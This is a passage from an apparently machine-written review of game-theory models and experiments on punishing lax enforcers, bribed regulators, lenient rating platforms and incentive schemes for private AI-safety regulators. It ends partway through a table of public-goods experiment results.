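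Their own solution has a finite number of layers. Suppose that everyone in a group of N people intends to cooperate and to punish, but each person fails to do so by mistake with probability e. Let c be the cost of punishing someone. A person who punishes cheats then loses about

N × e × c

compared with one who doesn't, because there are N × e accidental cheats to punish. To punish laxity, somebody must first cheat by mistake and somebody else must then fail to punish by mistake. The cost of this second layer is only about (N × e)² × c, and each further layer multiplies the cost by N × e again. It shrinks from layer to layer as long as the group averages less than one mistake per stage.

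The cost never reaches zero, so people who copy only the most successful will eventually abandon the top layer. Henrich and Boyd add a slight tendency to copy the majority. They measure it on a scale from 0, where people look only at success, to 1, where they look only at what is common. Take a group of 20 with a mistake rate of 1%, in which punishing costs 1 and takes 3 from the target:

| Top layer of punishment | Cost to those who carry it out | Conformity needed to keep it stable |
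|---|---|---|
| Punishing cheats | 0.2 | 0.0033 |
| Punishing those who spare cheats | 0.04 | 0.0007 |
| Punishing those who spare the lax | 0.008 | 0.0001 |

Without any punishment, conformity would have to exceed 0.5 to sustain cooperation. With enough layers of punishment, any amount of conformity can stabilize the top layer. People in each layer below then punish to avoid being punished themselves, and the people tempted to cheat cooperate for the same reason.

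This solution works best in small groups. In a group of 200 with the same mistake rate, there are about two mistakes per stage, and the higher layers are no longer a small burden. Mistakes must also continue to happen. In Henrich and Boyd's model, occasional accidental cheating keeps exposing lax enforcers, whereas in Axelrod's simulation cheating could stop entirely, and vengefulness then drifted. Sasaki and colleagues add that shirkers are harder to recognise at higher layers, because they do everything else that a punisher does.

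Conformity also preserves whatever is already common, including laxity. Henrich and Boyd acknowledge that a group in which nobody cooperates or punishes is stable too. They suggest that cooperation spreads between groups because people imitate more prosperous neighbours. Their model can explain how a strict profession stays strict, but to become strict, a lax profession would need a strict one nearby that visibly did better.

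### Refusing to help

Panchanathan and Boyd (2004) proposed refusing to help cheats instead of fining them. Suppose that members of a group sometimes need a favour, which takes 1 point from the helper and gives 3 to the recipient. A member who turns away a known cheat keeps 1 point, and the cheat misses out on 3. A lax member who helps the cheat loses the point. Enforcers now do better than lax members, so nobody needs to fine the lax members.

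Refusing to help a cheat must not damage the reputation of the person who refuses. If onlookers can't tell whether someone turned away a cheat or was just stingy, they may refuse to help that person. Honest members then have a reason to help even cheats. Members also need to know who cheated, which is often the hardest part of oversight.

For an auditor, losing clients is the equivalent of losing help. Clients could punish lax auditors at no cost by hiring strict ones, but only if they want strict audits. A developer who wants an easy audit benefits from hiring the lax auditor that others should avoid.

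### Paying before anyone cheats

In pool punishment, players pay in advance into a fund that fines cheats and can also fine anyone who did not pay. This eliminates the half-punisher, because the same payment covers both kinds of fine. It also exposes laxity even when nobody cheats, because a missing payment shows up at once. According to *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012), Sigmund and colleagues (2010) found that pool punishment can displace punishment by individuals if the pool also fines non-payers.

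Perc studied a public goods game in which players can contribute to a common project, and the contributions grow and are split equally among everyone. The players sit on a grid and imitate their neighbours. Punishers contribute to the project and put another 1 into a punishment pool. Lax players contribute only to the project and are fined, while cheats contribute to neither and are fined at least as much.

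Punishers and lax players differ only in that punishers pay 1 to the pool and lax players pay the fine for laxity, so the group that pays less should win. In one pair of simulations, the fine for laxity was half the fine for cheating. The punishers died out when the fine for cheating was 1.99, which put the fine for laxity just under 1, and the lax players died out when the fine for cheating was 2.01. After 100 steps, the two populations had still looked nearly the same.

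This abrupt transition also determined whether the pool could cover its costs. In favourable conditions it did so even with cheats on half the grid, but it never did if any lax players survived. Perc concludes that lax players threaten such institutions more than cheats do. The threshold explains much of this contrast, though, because lax players survive only when the fine for laxity is too small to protect punishers, and then nobody is left to fund the pool.

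Perc's pool fines people even when it has run out of money. Perc notes that the abruptness results from this simplification, which rules out any lasting mixture of punishers and lax players. The simplification also means that the model assumes a reliable collector. Henrich and Boyd object on the same grounds to explanations that rely on the state, which they describe as "relocating the costs of punishment outside the problem". A licence fee that pays for AI inspections would stop companies from free-riding on one another's payments, but it would not ensure that the inspectors did their job.

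Salahshour (2020), in *The evolution of punishing institutions*, removed the guaranteed collector by letting the pool spend only what its members had paid in. Random groups of nine played a public goods game, and the pool's money was split between fining cheats and fining cooperators who had not paid into it. Punishment failed to spread when either too little or nearly all of the money went to fining non-payers. A regulator with a fixed budget faces the same trade-off, since money spent on checking auditors can't be spent on checking the systems they audit.

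People have to accept that not paying is an offence before a pool can fine them for it. Sasaki and colleagues argue that this is circular, because the offence exists only once the pool does. They propose "preemptive punishment" as a way to start. The first punisher publicly punishes someone who has broken no rule and is too weak to retaliate. Onlookers tend to infer from the punishment that the victim did something wrong, and if the victim does not hit back, they begin to treat not paying as an offence.

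Sasaki and colleagues conjecture this but do not model it formally, so nobody knows how many onlookers it would take or how often it would fail. It also seems able to establish a bad rule as easily as a good one. If onlookers infer guilt from punishment alone, a company could teach its employees that reporting safety problems is wrong by punishing one employee who did so.

### When cheats punish too

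All these solutions assume that people punish only cheats and those who fail to punish them. But experimenters in many societies have observed cheats paying to punish cooperators, which is called antisocial punishment. This is a more serious objection than the regress, because second-order punishment protects any norm that is already common, including a norm among auditors of never reporting a client. Boyd and Richerson acknowledged this in the title of their 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

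*Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (Powers, Taylor and Bryson, 2012) models four types of player: cooperators who punish nobody, cheats who punish nobody, cooperators who punish cheats, and cheats who punish cooperators. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 0.1. Punishing lowers it by 0.1 if everyone around the player is a target, and being punished lowers it by 0.5 if everyone around the player is punishing them. In one large group, these payoffs imply that punishing cooperators gain on cheats who punish nobody once the punishing cooperators make up more than a third of the population. If the cheats also punish, the punishing cooperators need to make up more than 58%.

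Earlier researchers had suggested that dividing a population into groups would solve the problem, because cooperative groups prosper and grow. Powers and colleagues varied group size and how long groups lasted before their members dispersed, and found that antisocial punishment could still prevent cooperation from evolving under a range of these conditions.

A partial reply is that some cheats leave the antisocial punishing to others. Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, placed the same four types on a grid, in overlapping groups of five. They set the return on the common project too low for cooperation to survive without punishment. When punishing cooperators faced only punishing cheats, the cooperators died out whatever the cost of punishing or the size of the fine. When passive cheats and passive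 cooperators were also present, punishing cooperators could take over the whole grid.

The passive cheats allowed the punishing cooperators to spread. A punishing cheat beside a cluster of cooperators gives up some of its payoff to punish them, so a passive cheat in the same place does better. Passive cheats therefore formed a thin layer around the punishing cooperators and shielded them from the punishing cheats. The cooperators could defeat the passive cheats, so they expanded behind this layer as it moved. In one simulation on a grid of 640,000 players, punishing cooperators almost vanished before a surviving cluster grew to cover the whole grid.

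The shield forms only if punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff by a fairly large amount relative to the fine. If the loss is small, cheats who don't punish gain too little advantage to displace those who do. If it is too large, cheats win because cooperators can't sustain punishment either. The shield also requires stable neighbours, and in random groups with the same low return, cooperators die out. An industry in which every company can cheaply retaliate against any auditor resembles the random groups more than the grid.

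Cheats can also organise their own punishment. Salahshour let them run a pool that fined cooperators and any cheat who did not pay in. Such a pool would also fine the passive cheats who form the shield in Szolnoki and Perc's model. When punishment was effective but the common project brought low returns, Salahshour's simulated populations ended up almost entirely made up of cheats who punished, both in random groups and on a grid. Higher returns favoured cooperators who punished. In random groups, universal passive cheating, antisocial punishment by cheats, and punishment of cheats by cooperators were each stable unless returns were high enough to make cooperation worthwhile without punishment. The starting mix of strategies determined which prevailed.

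## Models in which overseers have interests of their own

The enforcers described so far neglect their work only to save the expense. Many real overseers also have an income that depends on what they find or overlook. An inspector may take bribes, and a rating agency may earn more when more products pass. In several models, overseers have incomes of this kind and copy whichever of their peers earn the most. Honest overseers then survive only if someone else makes honesty profitable. The models differ in who does this, who pays for it, and what happens if it stops.

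### Enforcers who take bribes

Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2019), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers*, added bribery to a public goods game with pool punishment. The pool fines only cheats, so cooperators who don't help pay for it, the lax overseers in this model, go unpunished. If a punisher accepts a cheat's bribe, the cheat pays that instead of the fine.

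Without bribes, the lax cooperators displace the punishers, and the cheats then take over. Bribes can prevent this by giving punishers an income. In Liu and colleagues' numerical examples, groups have five members, each contribution of 1 triples, and a punisher pays 0.5 into the pool. A lone punisher among four cheats gets back only 0.6 of its contribution and so ends up 0.9 behind the average cheat, before any bribes. Four bribes of 0.2 are too small to make up the difference, and everyone ends up cheating, but four bribes of 0.4 are enough for punishers to spread.

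Once punishers are common, each cheat has to bribe many of them, and cheating is no longer worthwhile. As cheats become rare, punishers earn less from bribes and cooperators overtake them. With few punishers left, the cheats return. If every cheat offers a bribe of 0.4 and every punisher accepts it, the population cycles endlessly around a mix of 44% cooperators, 31% cheats and 25% punishers. If only 80% of cheats offer bribes, the swings grow until nearly everyone is of one type, then nearly everyone is of the next. In a finite population, one of the types would eventually die out.

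Liu and colleagues also found a stable mixture of all three types, and concluded that corruption can, unexpectedly, stabilize cooperation. For this to happen, a punisher must expect to receive more in bribes from a cheat than the cheat expects to lose in bribes and fines combined. That is possible only if a bribe is worth more to the punisher than the cheat loses by giving it. In their example, the cheat loses 0.1 and the punisher gains 0.8. A cash bribe cannot meet this requirement, but a favour such as the promise of a job might.

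Nobody watches the enforcers in this model, and Liu and colleagues note that they included no anti-corruption control. The cheats pay for enforcement, and it disappears if they stop paying.

### Referees and regulators who earn a fee

An enforcer who refuses bribes needs another source of income, and *Supervised cooperation on interdependent public goods games* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides a fixed fee. The model places 2,500 players and 2,500 referees on two matching grids, and each referee oversees a public goods game among five neighbouring players. Fair referees receive this fee and take a share of every cheat's income as a fine. Corrupt referees receive no fee and collect a bribe from each cheat instead. Both players and referees copy neighbours who do better.

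If the fee is 0.5 and the bribe 0.2, corruption pays better only when at least three of the five players cheat. Honest refereeing therefore pays better when most players are honest, and it also makes cheating less attractive. In the simulations, clusters of cooperators and clusters of honest referees grew in the same places on the two grids. On a grid without referees, cooperators survived only if contributions were multiplied by more than about 3.74. With referees who could turn corrupt, cooperators needed a multiplier of about 3.0 when the fine was 5% of a cheat's income, and 2.4 when it was half.

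Larger bribes also helped cooperators, because a bribe takes money from a cheat just as a fine does. With fines at 20%, raising the bribe from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered the multiplier that cooperators needed from 2.7 to 2.2. Fair referees appeared only once the multiplier reached 2.4, so between 2.2 and 2.4 some players cooperated even though every referee was corrupt.

The fee mattered most when fines and bribes were both small. With bribes of 0.1, a corrupt referee can collect at most 0.5 from a group of five. All the referees became corrupt when the fee was 0.3, and all were fair when it was 0.7. But fair referees deter nobody when the fines are tiny, so the result resembles the P+U state in the model by Sun and colleagues, where every investor punishes and every trustee cheats.

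Ling and colleagues assume that corrupt referees lose their fee, but their model does not include anyone who identifies which referees are corrupt. *Supervised tax compliance and evasion from a spatial evolutionary game perspective* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It models citizens who pay or evade a tax of 1, and regulators who, corrupt or not, receive a fee for every taxpayer in their group. Corrupt regulators also collect bribes, but have to spend a fixed amount on hiding them.

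In any group, a corrupt regulator now earns more than a fair one whenever the bribes exceed the cost of hiding them. Fair regulators can still earn more on average, because their groups tend to contain more taxpayers and so bring in more fees. When hiding bribes cost nothing, this advantage was too small and all regulators became corrupt.

Some citizens paid their taxes even then. In one set of runs, each unit of tax produced two units of public benefit and hiding bribes cost almost nothing. About half the citizens paid when evasion required a bribe of 0.48, and none did when it required 0.42. But with a fine of 1.2, compliance was hardest to establish when the bribe was about 45% of the fine, not when it was smallest. Bribes below 6% did not cover regulators' cost of hiding them, and bribes above 75% saved evaders so little that they might as well have paid the tax.

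Li and colleagues conclude that governments should pay regulators more and crack down on corrupt ones. Higher pay works in their model because it depends on the number of taxpayers, which is larger where regulators are fair. A flat salary would add the same amount to the payoffs of fair and corrupt regulators, so the difference between those payoffs would not change.

A harder problem with the crackdown is that it depends on an investigator who isn't in the model. Regulators spend money on hiding bribes only if somebody might find them, and the model implicitly assumes that this person needs no budget and takes no bribes. Without the investigator, hiding costs nothing and every regulator becomes corrupt.

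### A platform that gains from lenient ratings

An overseer can profit from leniency without any secret deal. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) models a platform that rates sellers and takes a commission on each sale. A buyer who trusts a seller pays first. A good seller then delivers, and both sides gain g, the benefit of good faith. A bad seller delivers nothing and gains 1, while the buyer loses 1. Since g is less than 1, a seller earns more on any single sale by cheating.

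Buyers see the platform's label for a seller but not the seller's type. The platform labels a good seller "good" with probability a, the true-positive rate, and a bad seller "good" with probability b, the false-positive rate. Raising b makes the ratings more lenient.

Since the platform makes mistakes, some sellers with a "bad" label are in fact good. Let x be the share of good sellers. Buying from a seller with a "bad" label is worthwhile on average if

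g × x × (1 − a) > (1 − x) × (1 − b).

The left side is the expected gain from good sellers whom the platform has mislabelled, and the right side is the expected loss to bad sellers whom it has labelled correctly. When x is high enough to satisfy this condition, buyers ignore the labels and buy from everyone. Bad sellers then earn more than good ones, and other sellers copy them. When x is lower, buyers insist on a "good" label. Good sellers carry that label more often, and if this outweighs their smaller profit per sale, their share rises. The population therefore settles at the point where the two sides are equal:

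x = (1 − b) / (g × (1 − a) + (1 − b)).

When a is 0.9 and g is 0.85, about 90% of sellers are good if b is 0.2, and about 85% are if b is 0.5.

At this point, buyers take every offer from a seller with a "good" label and half the offers from sellers with a "bad" one. The same payoffs show what leniency does for the platform and for buyers. The commission here is 0.5 per sale:

| False-positive rate b | Good sellers | Sales per 100 buyers | Average gain per buyer |
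|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 90% | 91.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 85% | 92.1 | 0.58 |
| 0.60 | 82% | 92.4 | 0.53 |
| 0.65 | Trust collapses | 0 | 0 |

Sales rise with leniency because the extra sales by bad sellers outnumber those lost as good sellers become rarer. But raising b from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the platform's revenue by only half a percent, and it reduces the buyers' average gain by about 14%. If the platform never mislabels a good seller, it gains nothing from leniency.

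The limit comes from the sellers. With f as the commission, good sellers do better than bad ones among careful buyers only if

b < a × (g − f) / (1 − f).

In the table this limit is 0.63. Beyond it, bad sellers take over, buyers stop buying and the platform earns nothing. Revenue is highest just below the limit, so a platform that slightly overestimated the limit could lose all its revenue. A higher commission lowers the limit, because it takes a larger share of a good seller's profit than of a bad seller's. At a commission of 0.72, b has to stay below 0.42. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin found that a platform free to set its own commission often does best with a high commission and fairly accurate ratings, which is good for buyers and bad for sellers.

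They also considered platforms that have to pay for accuracy. If the commission was fixed, the most profitable choice was often to spend money both on recognising good sellers and on making bad ones harder to recognise.

Buyers keep this platform in check, and they bear the losses when its ratings are wrong. If they bought from every seller regardless of label, bad sellers would take over and the platform would go on collecting its commission. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin also assume that buyers know both error rates and the share of good sellers exactly. If buyers were slow to notice a change in the ratings, the platform could exceed the limit until they did. A company that certified AI systems and took a fee on each sale would have the same reason to be lenient, and its customers would probably know much less about its error rates.

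### Paying AI regulators for each violation they catch

Under a proposal for regulatory markets, a government would set safety targets for AI, license private regulators, and require every AI company to hire one. These regulators would be businesses, so the government would have to make good regulation profitable. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways of doing so.

In the model, AI companies race to be first with a new capability. A company that neglects safety moves faster but risks a disaster. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection methods. A diligent regulator spends 1 and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a lax one spends nothing and catches nobody. A company that gets caught has to slow down. Companies see how diligent their regulator is before they decide how safe to be, and some are safe only if the regulator is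 diligent.

Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch rewards diligence only while there are unsafe companies to catch. Suppose the bounty is 2 and all companies are unsafe. A diligent regulator expects to earn 1.2 per company and spends 1, so it profits from being diligent. But when companies notice that regulators have become diligent, they start to behave safely. The bounties stop, and each diligent regulator loses 1. Regulators then stop spending on diligence, and the companies that were safe only under diligent regulators become unsafe again.

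A regulator who considers investing at this point gains nothing by it. The companies would become safe as soon as they saw the investment, and the bounty would never arrive. Raising the bounty does not help, since any amount multiplied by zero violations is still zero. (The bounty in Bova and colleagues' own simulations was 1.2, which fails even sooner. A diligent regulator would expect only 0.72 from an unsafe company, less than the cost of diligence.)

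Bounties can even reward laxity. Lax regulators oversee unsafe companies, so they collect some bounties if they occasionally happen to find a violation, while diligent regulators collect none because their companies are safe.

Bova and colleagues add that regulators who depend on bounties have a motive to exaggerate or invent violations when companies are behaving well. They also warn that a reputation system creates the same incentives as an explicit bounty if it gives the most credit to regulators who report the most violations and reputation brings in business.

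### Paying regulators unless they miss something

The alternative is to pay every regulator and take the money back from those who let an unsafe company through. Bova and colleagues call this a vigilant incentive. With a payment of 1.2 under either scheme, their regulators earn the following:

| How companies behave | Bounty, diligent | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, diligent | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
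| Safe only under a diligent regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The top row shows why the vigilant incentive works better. A diligent regulator deters these companies, so it has no violations to miss and keeps the payment, while a lax regulator lets unsafe companies through and loses it. The regulator gains from diligence here as long as the payment exceeds 1, the cost of diligence. The government is in effect paying for deterrence, which leaves no violations to count.

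The other rows show two weaknesses. If companies are safe whatever regulators do, laxity has no consequences and lax regulators earn more. In the simulations, companies sometimes drifted into always being safe. Regulators then became complacent, and unsafe behaviour returned. Vengefulness decayed in the same way in Axelrod's simulations once cheating had stopped. Planting violations to see which regulators report them would help here too.

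If companies are unsafe whatever regulators do, regulators do not gain from diligence either. Companies compete in pairs, and a regulator keeps the payment only if it catches both, which happens 36% of the time. The payment would have to exceed about 2.8 to make diligence worthwhile. Bova and colleagues advise against paying so much in most cases, because regulators would then also slow down companies whose risks are worth taking. To avoid this, they accept some remaining unsafe behaviour, unless the harm to the public is large.

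A government that regulated companies directly, with the same 60% detection rate, would deter more unsafe behaviour. It would also hold back worthwhile projects more often, because it would keep inspecting where inspection did no good. Bova and colleagues prefer the regulatory market for this reason, but add that the government must still monitor AI companies independently to learn whether regulators are doing their job.

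Their payoffs imply a government that discovers every miss at no cost. A small change to the model shows how much depends on this. Suppose the government learns of a lax regulator's miss only with probability d, and takes back the payment P when it does. Against companies that are safe only under diligent regulators, a diligent regulator earns P − 1 and a lax one expects P × (1 − d). Diligence pays only if

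P × d > 1.

With a payment of 1.2, the government has to discover at least 83% of the misses. A government that could do that would be better at detection than the diligent regulators, who catch 60% of unsafe companies, and would hardly need them. If regulators stood to lose 5, the government would have to discover only 20% of the misses. That loss could include a fine or the loss of a licence as well as the payment, so the government would not have to pay out the whole 5. But harsh penalties could keep private regulators out of the market, since even diligent ones miss some unsafe companies.

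In this model, the government monitors the regulators, and the public or the industry has to fund the payments. If the government stops monitoring them, d falls to zero, every regulator keeps the payment, and lax regulators earn 1 more than diligent ones. Companies might also reward regulators for approving their systems. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that such rewards could outweigh anything the government offers, but leave them out of the model.

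### Users who trust only diligent regulators

In the model by Alalawi and colleagues, regulators earn money whenever a user adopts AI. As long as users cannot tell diligent regulators from shirkers, both kinds of regulator earn the same from adoptions, so shirking always pays better.

Alalawi and colleagues first had the government reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. Under this bounty, enforcement rises and falls in cycles rather than collapsing for good. In one example, enforcement costs 0.5 and each violation caught brings in 1.5 after the cost of punishing it. If all users adopt AI, enforcing is worthwhile only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developers save 0.5 by neglecting safety and lose 1.5 if an enforcing regulator oversees them, so they comply only while more than a third of regulators enforce. Once most developers comply, regulators enforce less,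 violations return, and the bounties become worth collecting again.

The models by Bova and colleagues and by Alalawi and colleagues differ in how developers learn. In the first, companies observe a regulator's diligence and adjust at once, so a diligent regulator never finds a violation. In the second, developers only copy one another's successes, so violations last long enough to make some enforcement worthwhile. Real developers are probably in between, since they know a good deal about their auditors but cannot redesign a product immediately.

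The other remedy gives users control over regulators' income. Every regulator has a public reputation, and users adopt AI only if that reputation is good, so a regulator that shirks earns nothing. If each adoption brings the regulator 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, enforcement is profitable even without a bounty once more than an eighth of users are willing to adopt when the regulator's reputation is good. Regulators also have no reason to relax once developers comply, because their income comes from adoptions rather than violations.

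If enforcement costs 5, more than the 4 that an adoption brings in, conditional trust is not enough. Conditional trust can then even do harm if users would benefit from AI despite its flaws, because those who wait for a diligent regulator miss that benefit.

The burden of this arrangement falls on users, who go without AI when the regulator is poor, although they learn the regulators' reputations for free. If users trusted every regulator equally again, regulators would again profit from shirking. The arrangement also works only because the regulators' income depends on users, who are harmed when an unsafe system passes, rather than on developers, who may prefer a lenient auditor.

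### Commentators who investigate

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds a population of commentators, such as journalists, who advise users whether to adopt an AI system. Commentators can investigate before they advise, or save the expense and guess. Correct advice improves a commentator's reputation and wrong advice damages it. The paper also runs the game with language models playing the parts.

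Let w be the probability that a guess is wrong, B the value of being right and D the damage from being wrong. If users follow the advice, a commentator who investigates gains B minus the cost of the investigation. One who guesses expects (1 − w) × B − w × D. Investigation therefore pays if it costs less than

w × (B + D).

If only some users follow commentators' advice, this figure shrinks in proportion. When guesses are wrong half the time and B and D are both 1, an investigation is worth up to 1 if everybody follows the advice, and up to 0.3 if 30% do. Commentators also have less reason to investigate when guessing is usually right.

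Balabanova and colleagues let commentators investigate either developers or regulators, and the choice affects whether regulators gain from enforcing the rules. If commentators reliably expose unsafe developers, users avoid those developers' products without any help from regulators. Enforcement then costs regulators money and earns them nothing extra, so commentators end up replacing them. If commentators instead reliably expose lax regulators, those regulators lose their income, and enforcing the rules is profitable whenever a user's adoption of a product earns the regulator more than enforcement costs. Developers then also face the regulators' penalties, which commentators cannot impose.

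Balabanova and colleagues conclude that the media can act as a form of "soft" regulation where formal regulation is missing, and that good governance depends on the cost of high-quality commentary and the rewards for it. Commentators bear the cost of their own investigations, and users keep them honest by rewarding accuracy. This works only if mistakes are discovered. If nobody found out that an approved system was unsafe, wrong advice would help a commentator's reputation as much as right advice, and commentators would have no reason to bear the cost of investigating.

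### Users who check for themselves

In the model by Bashir and colleagues, users check products themselves. They need no overseer, because a user who skips a check and adopts an unsafe product suffers the consequences. But even when checks are easy, an institution is still needed to punish unsafe developers, and the model assumes that institution is honest.

Users can also free-ride on one another's checks, because a user who exposes an unsafe AI system protects all its other users. When an unsafe system injures people who never chose to use it, their losses give its users no reason to check.

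## Experiments on whether people punish those who do not punish

In Sun and colleagues' trust game, punishers fine every lax investor they meet. To test whether people do this, experimenters have volunteers play games for real money. Some volunteers cheat or ignore cheating, and others can give up part of their earnings to reduce somebody else's.

In *Cooperation in social dilemmas*, Kiyonari and Barclay (2008) ran three experiments in which participants played a cooperative game and could punish and reward one another. Participants did not punish people who had let cheats go, and they did not reward people who had punished cheats. Nor did they think better of punishers than of non-punishers who were clearly unwilling to use any sanction to support cooperation. But they did support people who rewarded cooperators, by rewarding them or punishing those who gave no rewards. In a talk on the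 same question, *Punishing non-cooperators doesn't yield a solution to the problem of cooperation*, Kiyonari called voluntary second-order punishment "very rare". Rewards for rewarders were common enough to cover what the rewarders had spent.

Among people like these, a lax overseer would run little risk of being punished. Overseers would recover the money they spent on rewarding good behaviour, but not the money they spent on fining cheats.

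In *When do we punish people who don’t?*, Martin, Jordan and colleagues (2019) used games played for money and short descriptions of everyday situations to compare how people treat victims and observers who fail to punish an offender. Participants consistently punished the passive observers, but they punished passive victims less, and sometimes not at all. Perhaps people think that a victim is free to forgive, whereas an observer who does nothing has neglected a duty.

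Sun and colleagues assume that investors in a trust game punish laxity. But an investor is a victim whenever a trustee cheats, and Martin and colleagues found that victims punished laxity the least. Auditors and regulators are observers, so the experiments suggest that they are more likely than investors to punish it.

### Three observers and a cheat

*Collective Sanction Enforcement* (Kamei, Sharma and Walker, 2025) reports the experiment that most resembles a group of monitors. Two players start with 40 points each and decide whether to send 16 to the other, who receives triple that amount. If both send, each ends up with 72 points. If only one does, the sender has 24 and the cheat has 88. If neither does, both keep their 40.

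Observers watched these players. Each observer had 60 points, which the players' choices did not affect, and decided in advance how much to spend on punishing each player in every possible case. An observer could spend up to 10 points on each player, and each point spent took 3 from that player. Some pairs of players had one observer and others had three. In a further set of groups, the three observers could afterwards punish one another at the same rate. Each of them read 30 descriptions of what the other two might have done and chose a response to each, without knowing which one or two were real. The participants were anonymous and played once, so nobody could build a reputation or take revenge later.

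Kamei and colleagues recruited 254 people at Newcastle University in the UK and 262 at Ashoka University in Sonipat, India. They chose the two countries because extended family ties have historically been looser in the UK than in India. Earlier research had linked loose family ties to a greater willingness to punish on a stranger's behalf.

When a cheat had exploited a cooperator, a lone observer in the UK punished the cheat 83% of the time and spent 4.1 points on average. In India the figures were 37% and 1.1 points. The table gives players' average payoffs after fines when the other player cooperates. Without fines, a cooperator would get 72 and a cheat 88.

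| Observers | UK, cooperator | UK, cheat | India, cooperator | India, cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.4 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 84.2 |
| Three | 68.0 | 66.0 | 66.9 | 67.7 |
| Three who can punish one another | 64.4 | 58.0 | 63.9 | 71.5 |

In the UK, each observer punished less when there were other observers. These payoffs imply that each of three observers spent about 2.4 points on punishing a cheat, compared with 3.9 for a lone observer (the figure of 4.1 comes from a slightly different way of averaging). Cheats still lost more in total because three people were fining them. When observers could also punish one another, each spent about 3.3 points on a cheat, and they did not differ significantly from lone observers in how often they punished or how much they spent. This second layer of punishment therefore restored much of the spending that was lost when observers were in a group. It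 also made cheating clearly less profitable than cooperating with a cooperator, which three observers without a second layer had not done.

In India, each observer was somewhat more likely to punish a cheat when there were three observers than when there was one, though the increase was not statistically significant. Letting the three observers punish one another brought no visible benefit. Cheats lost about 17 points when observers had this power and about 20 when they did not.

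The Indian observers did not tolerate laxity. The next table shows how often observers punished a peer whose decision differed from their own.

| What the peer had done | UK | India |
|---|---|---|
| Punished a cheat who exploited a cooperator less than the observer did | 55% of 238 cases | 61% of 159 |
| Punished a cheat whose partner also cheated less than the observer did | 47% of 119 | 45% of 94 |
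| Punished a cooperator whose partner also cooperated more than the observer did | 48% of 596 | 26% of 646 |
| Punished a cooperator whose partner cheated more than the observer did | 45% of 613 | 30% of 672 |

Observers in the UK and India punished lenient peers about equally often, but British observers were much more likely to punish a peer for antisocial punishment. Kamei and colleagues suggest that this difference helps to explain why the second layer worked only in the UK. The payoffs suggest a simpler reason, which is that British observers fined the cheats themselves more heavily. With the second layer in place, cheats who exploited a cooperator lost 30 points to fines in the UK and about 17 in India, while cooperators in cooperating pairs lost about 8 in both countries.

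A lax observer risks punishment only from peers who are not lax themselves. The smallest possible fine takes 6 points, so if both peers have punished the cheat, a lax observer can expect to lose at least 6.6 points at the British rate of 55%. That is more than the 4.5 points or so that diligent observers spent on punishing the cheat. With only one diligent peer, the minimum expected loss is 3.3 points, so being lax may leave the observer better off. In the groups with a second layer, 74% of British observers punished an exploiting cheat but only 48% of Indian observers did, so lax observers in India had fewer diligent peers who might punish them. As in the models, the second layer helps most where diligence is already common.

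The second layer did not measurably change what the players did. In the UK, 67% cooperated with one observer, 81% with three, and 63% with three who could punish one another, and these differences were not statistically significant. Cooperating had become the better choice against a cooperator, but cheating was still better against a cheat. The British payoffs imply that a player gained from cooperating only if at least 59% of others cooperated too, close to the share who did. Kamei and colleagues note that, based on past experiments with similar payoffs, more than 70% of players would be expected to cooperate, but they leave open whether that would happen here over repeated rounds. They sampled only one university in each country, so the contrast between countries may reflect the universities as much as the societies.

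### Retaliation and misdirected fines

These observers had not interacted before and would not interact again. In most other experiments on second-order punishment, the punishers also play the cooperative game, typically a public goods game, and stay in the same group for many rounds.

Punishment often brings such groups little profit even without a second layer of punishment. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004), in *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, reanalysed several earlier experiments. In one of them, groups of four played for ten rounds and could pay 0.25 to take 1 from another player. The option to punish raised the average contribution from 4.75 to 6.93 out of 10. But players spent 0.33 per round on punishing and lost 1.31 to fines, so their average earnings fell from 12.85 to 12.52 (a difference that was not statistically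 significant). Players would have broken even with a fifth less punishment if contributions had stayed as high. Cinyabuguma and colleagues attribute roughly a fifth of the punishment to fines on high contributors, which discourage contributing.

A second layer of punishment might deter fines on high contributors, because players can use it against anyone who imposes them. In *Can second-order punishment deter perverse punishment?*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2006) reported that high contributors received fewer fines, but that players also misused the second layer in ways that reduced the group's earnings. Overall, contributions and earnings rose slightly, but not significantly. In their 2004 paper, they describe retaliation as moving from one level of the experiment to another.

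*In Broad Daylight* (Kamei and Putterman, 2015) examines when a second layer of punishment is useful and when it is harmful. In the experiment, 324 students at Brown University played in groups of four for 15 rounds. In each round, players could contribute up to 20 points and then pay 1 point to take 3 from another player. The versions of the game differed in what players learned about who had punished whom, and in whether players had a separate stage for responding to that punishment.

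| Fines that players could trace | Separate stage for responding | Past rounds on display | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with identities reshuffled each round | No | No | 14.5 |
| Fines on themselves | Yes | No | 10.3 |
| Fines on themselves | Yes | Yes | 13.7 |
| Fines on themselves | No | Last round only | 16.5 |
| None, with fixed identities | No | No | 14.0 |
| All fines in the group | Yes | No | 14.9 |
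| All fines in the group | Yes | Yes | 18.3 |
| All fines in the group | No | Yes | 16.7 |

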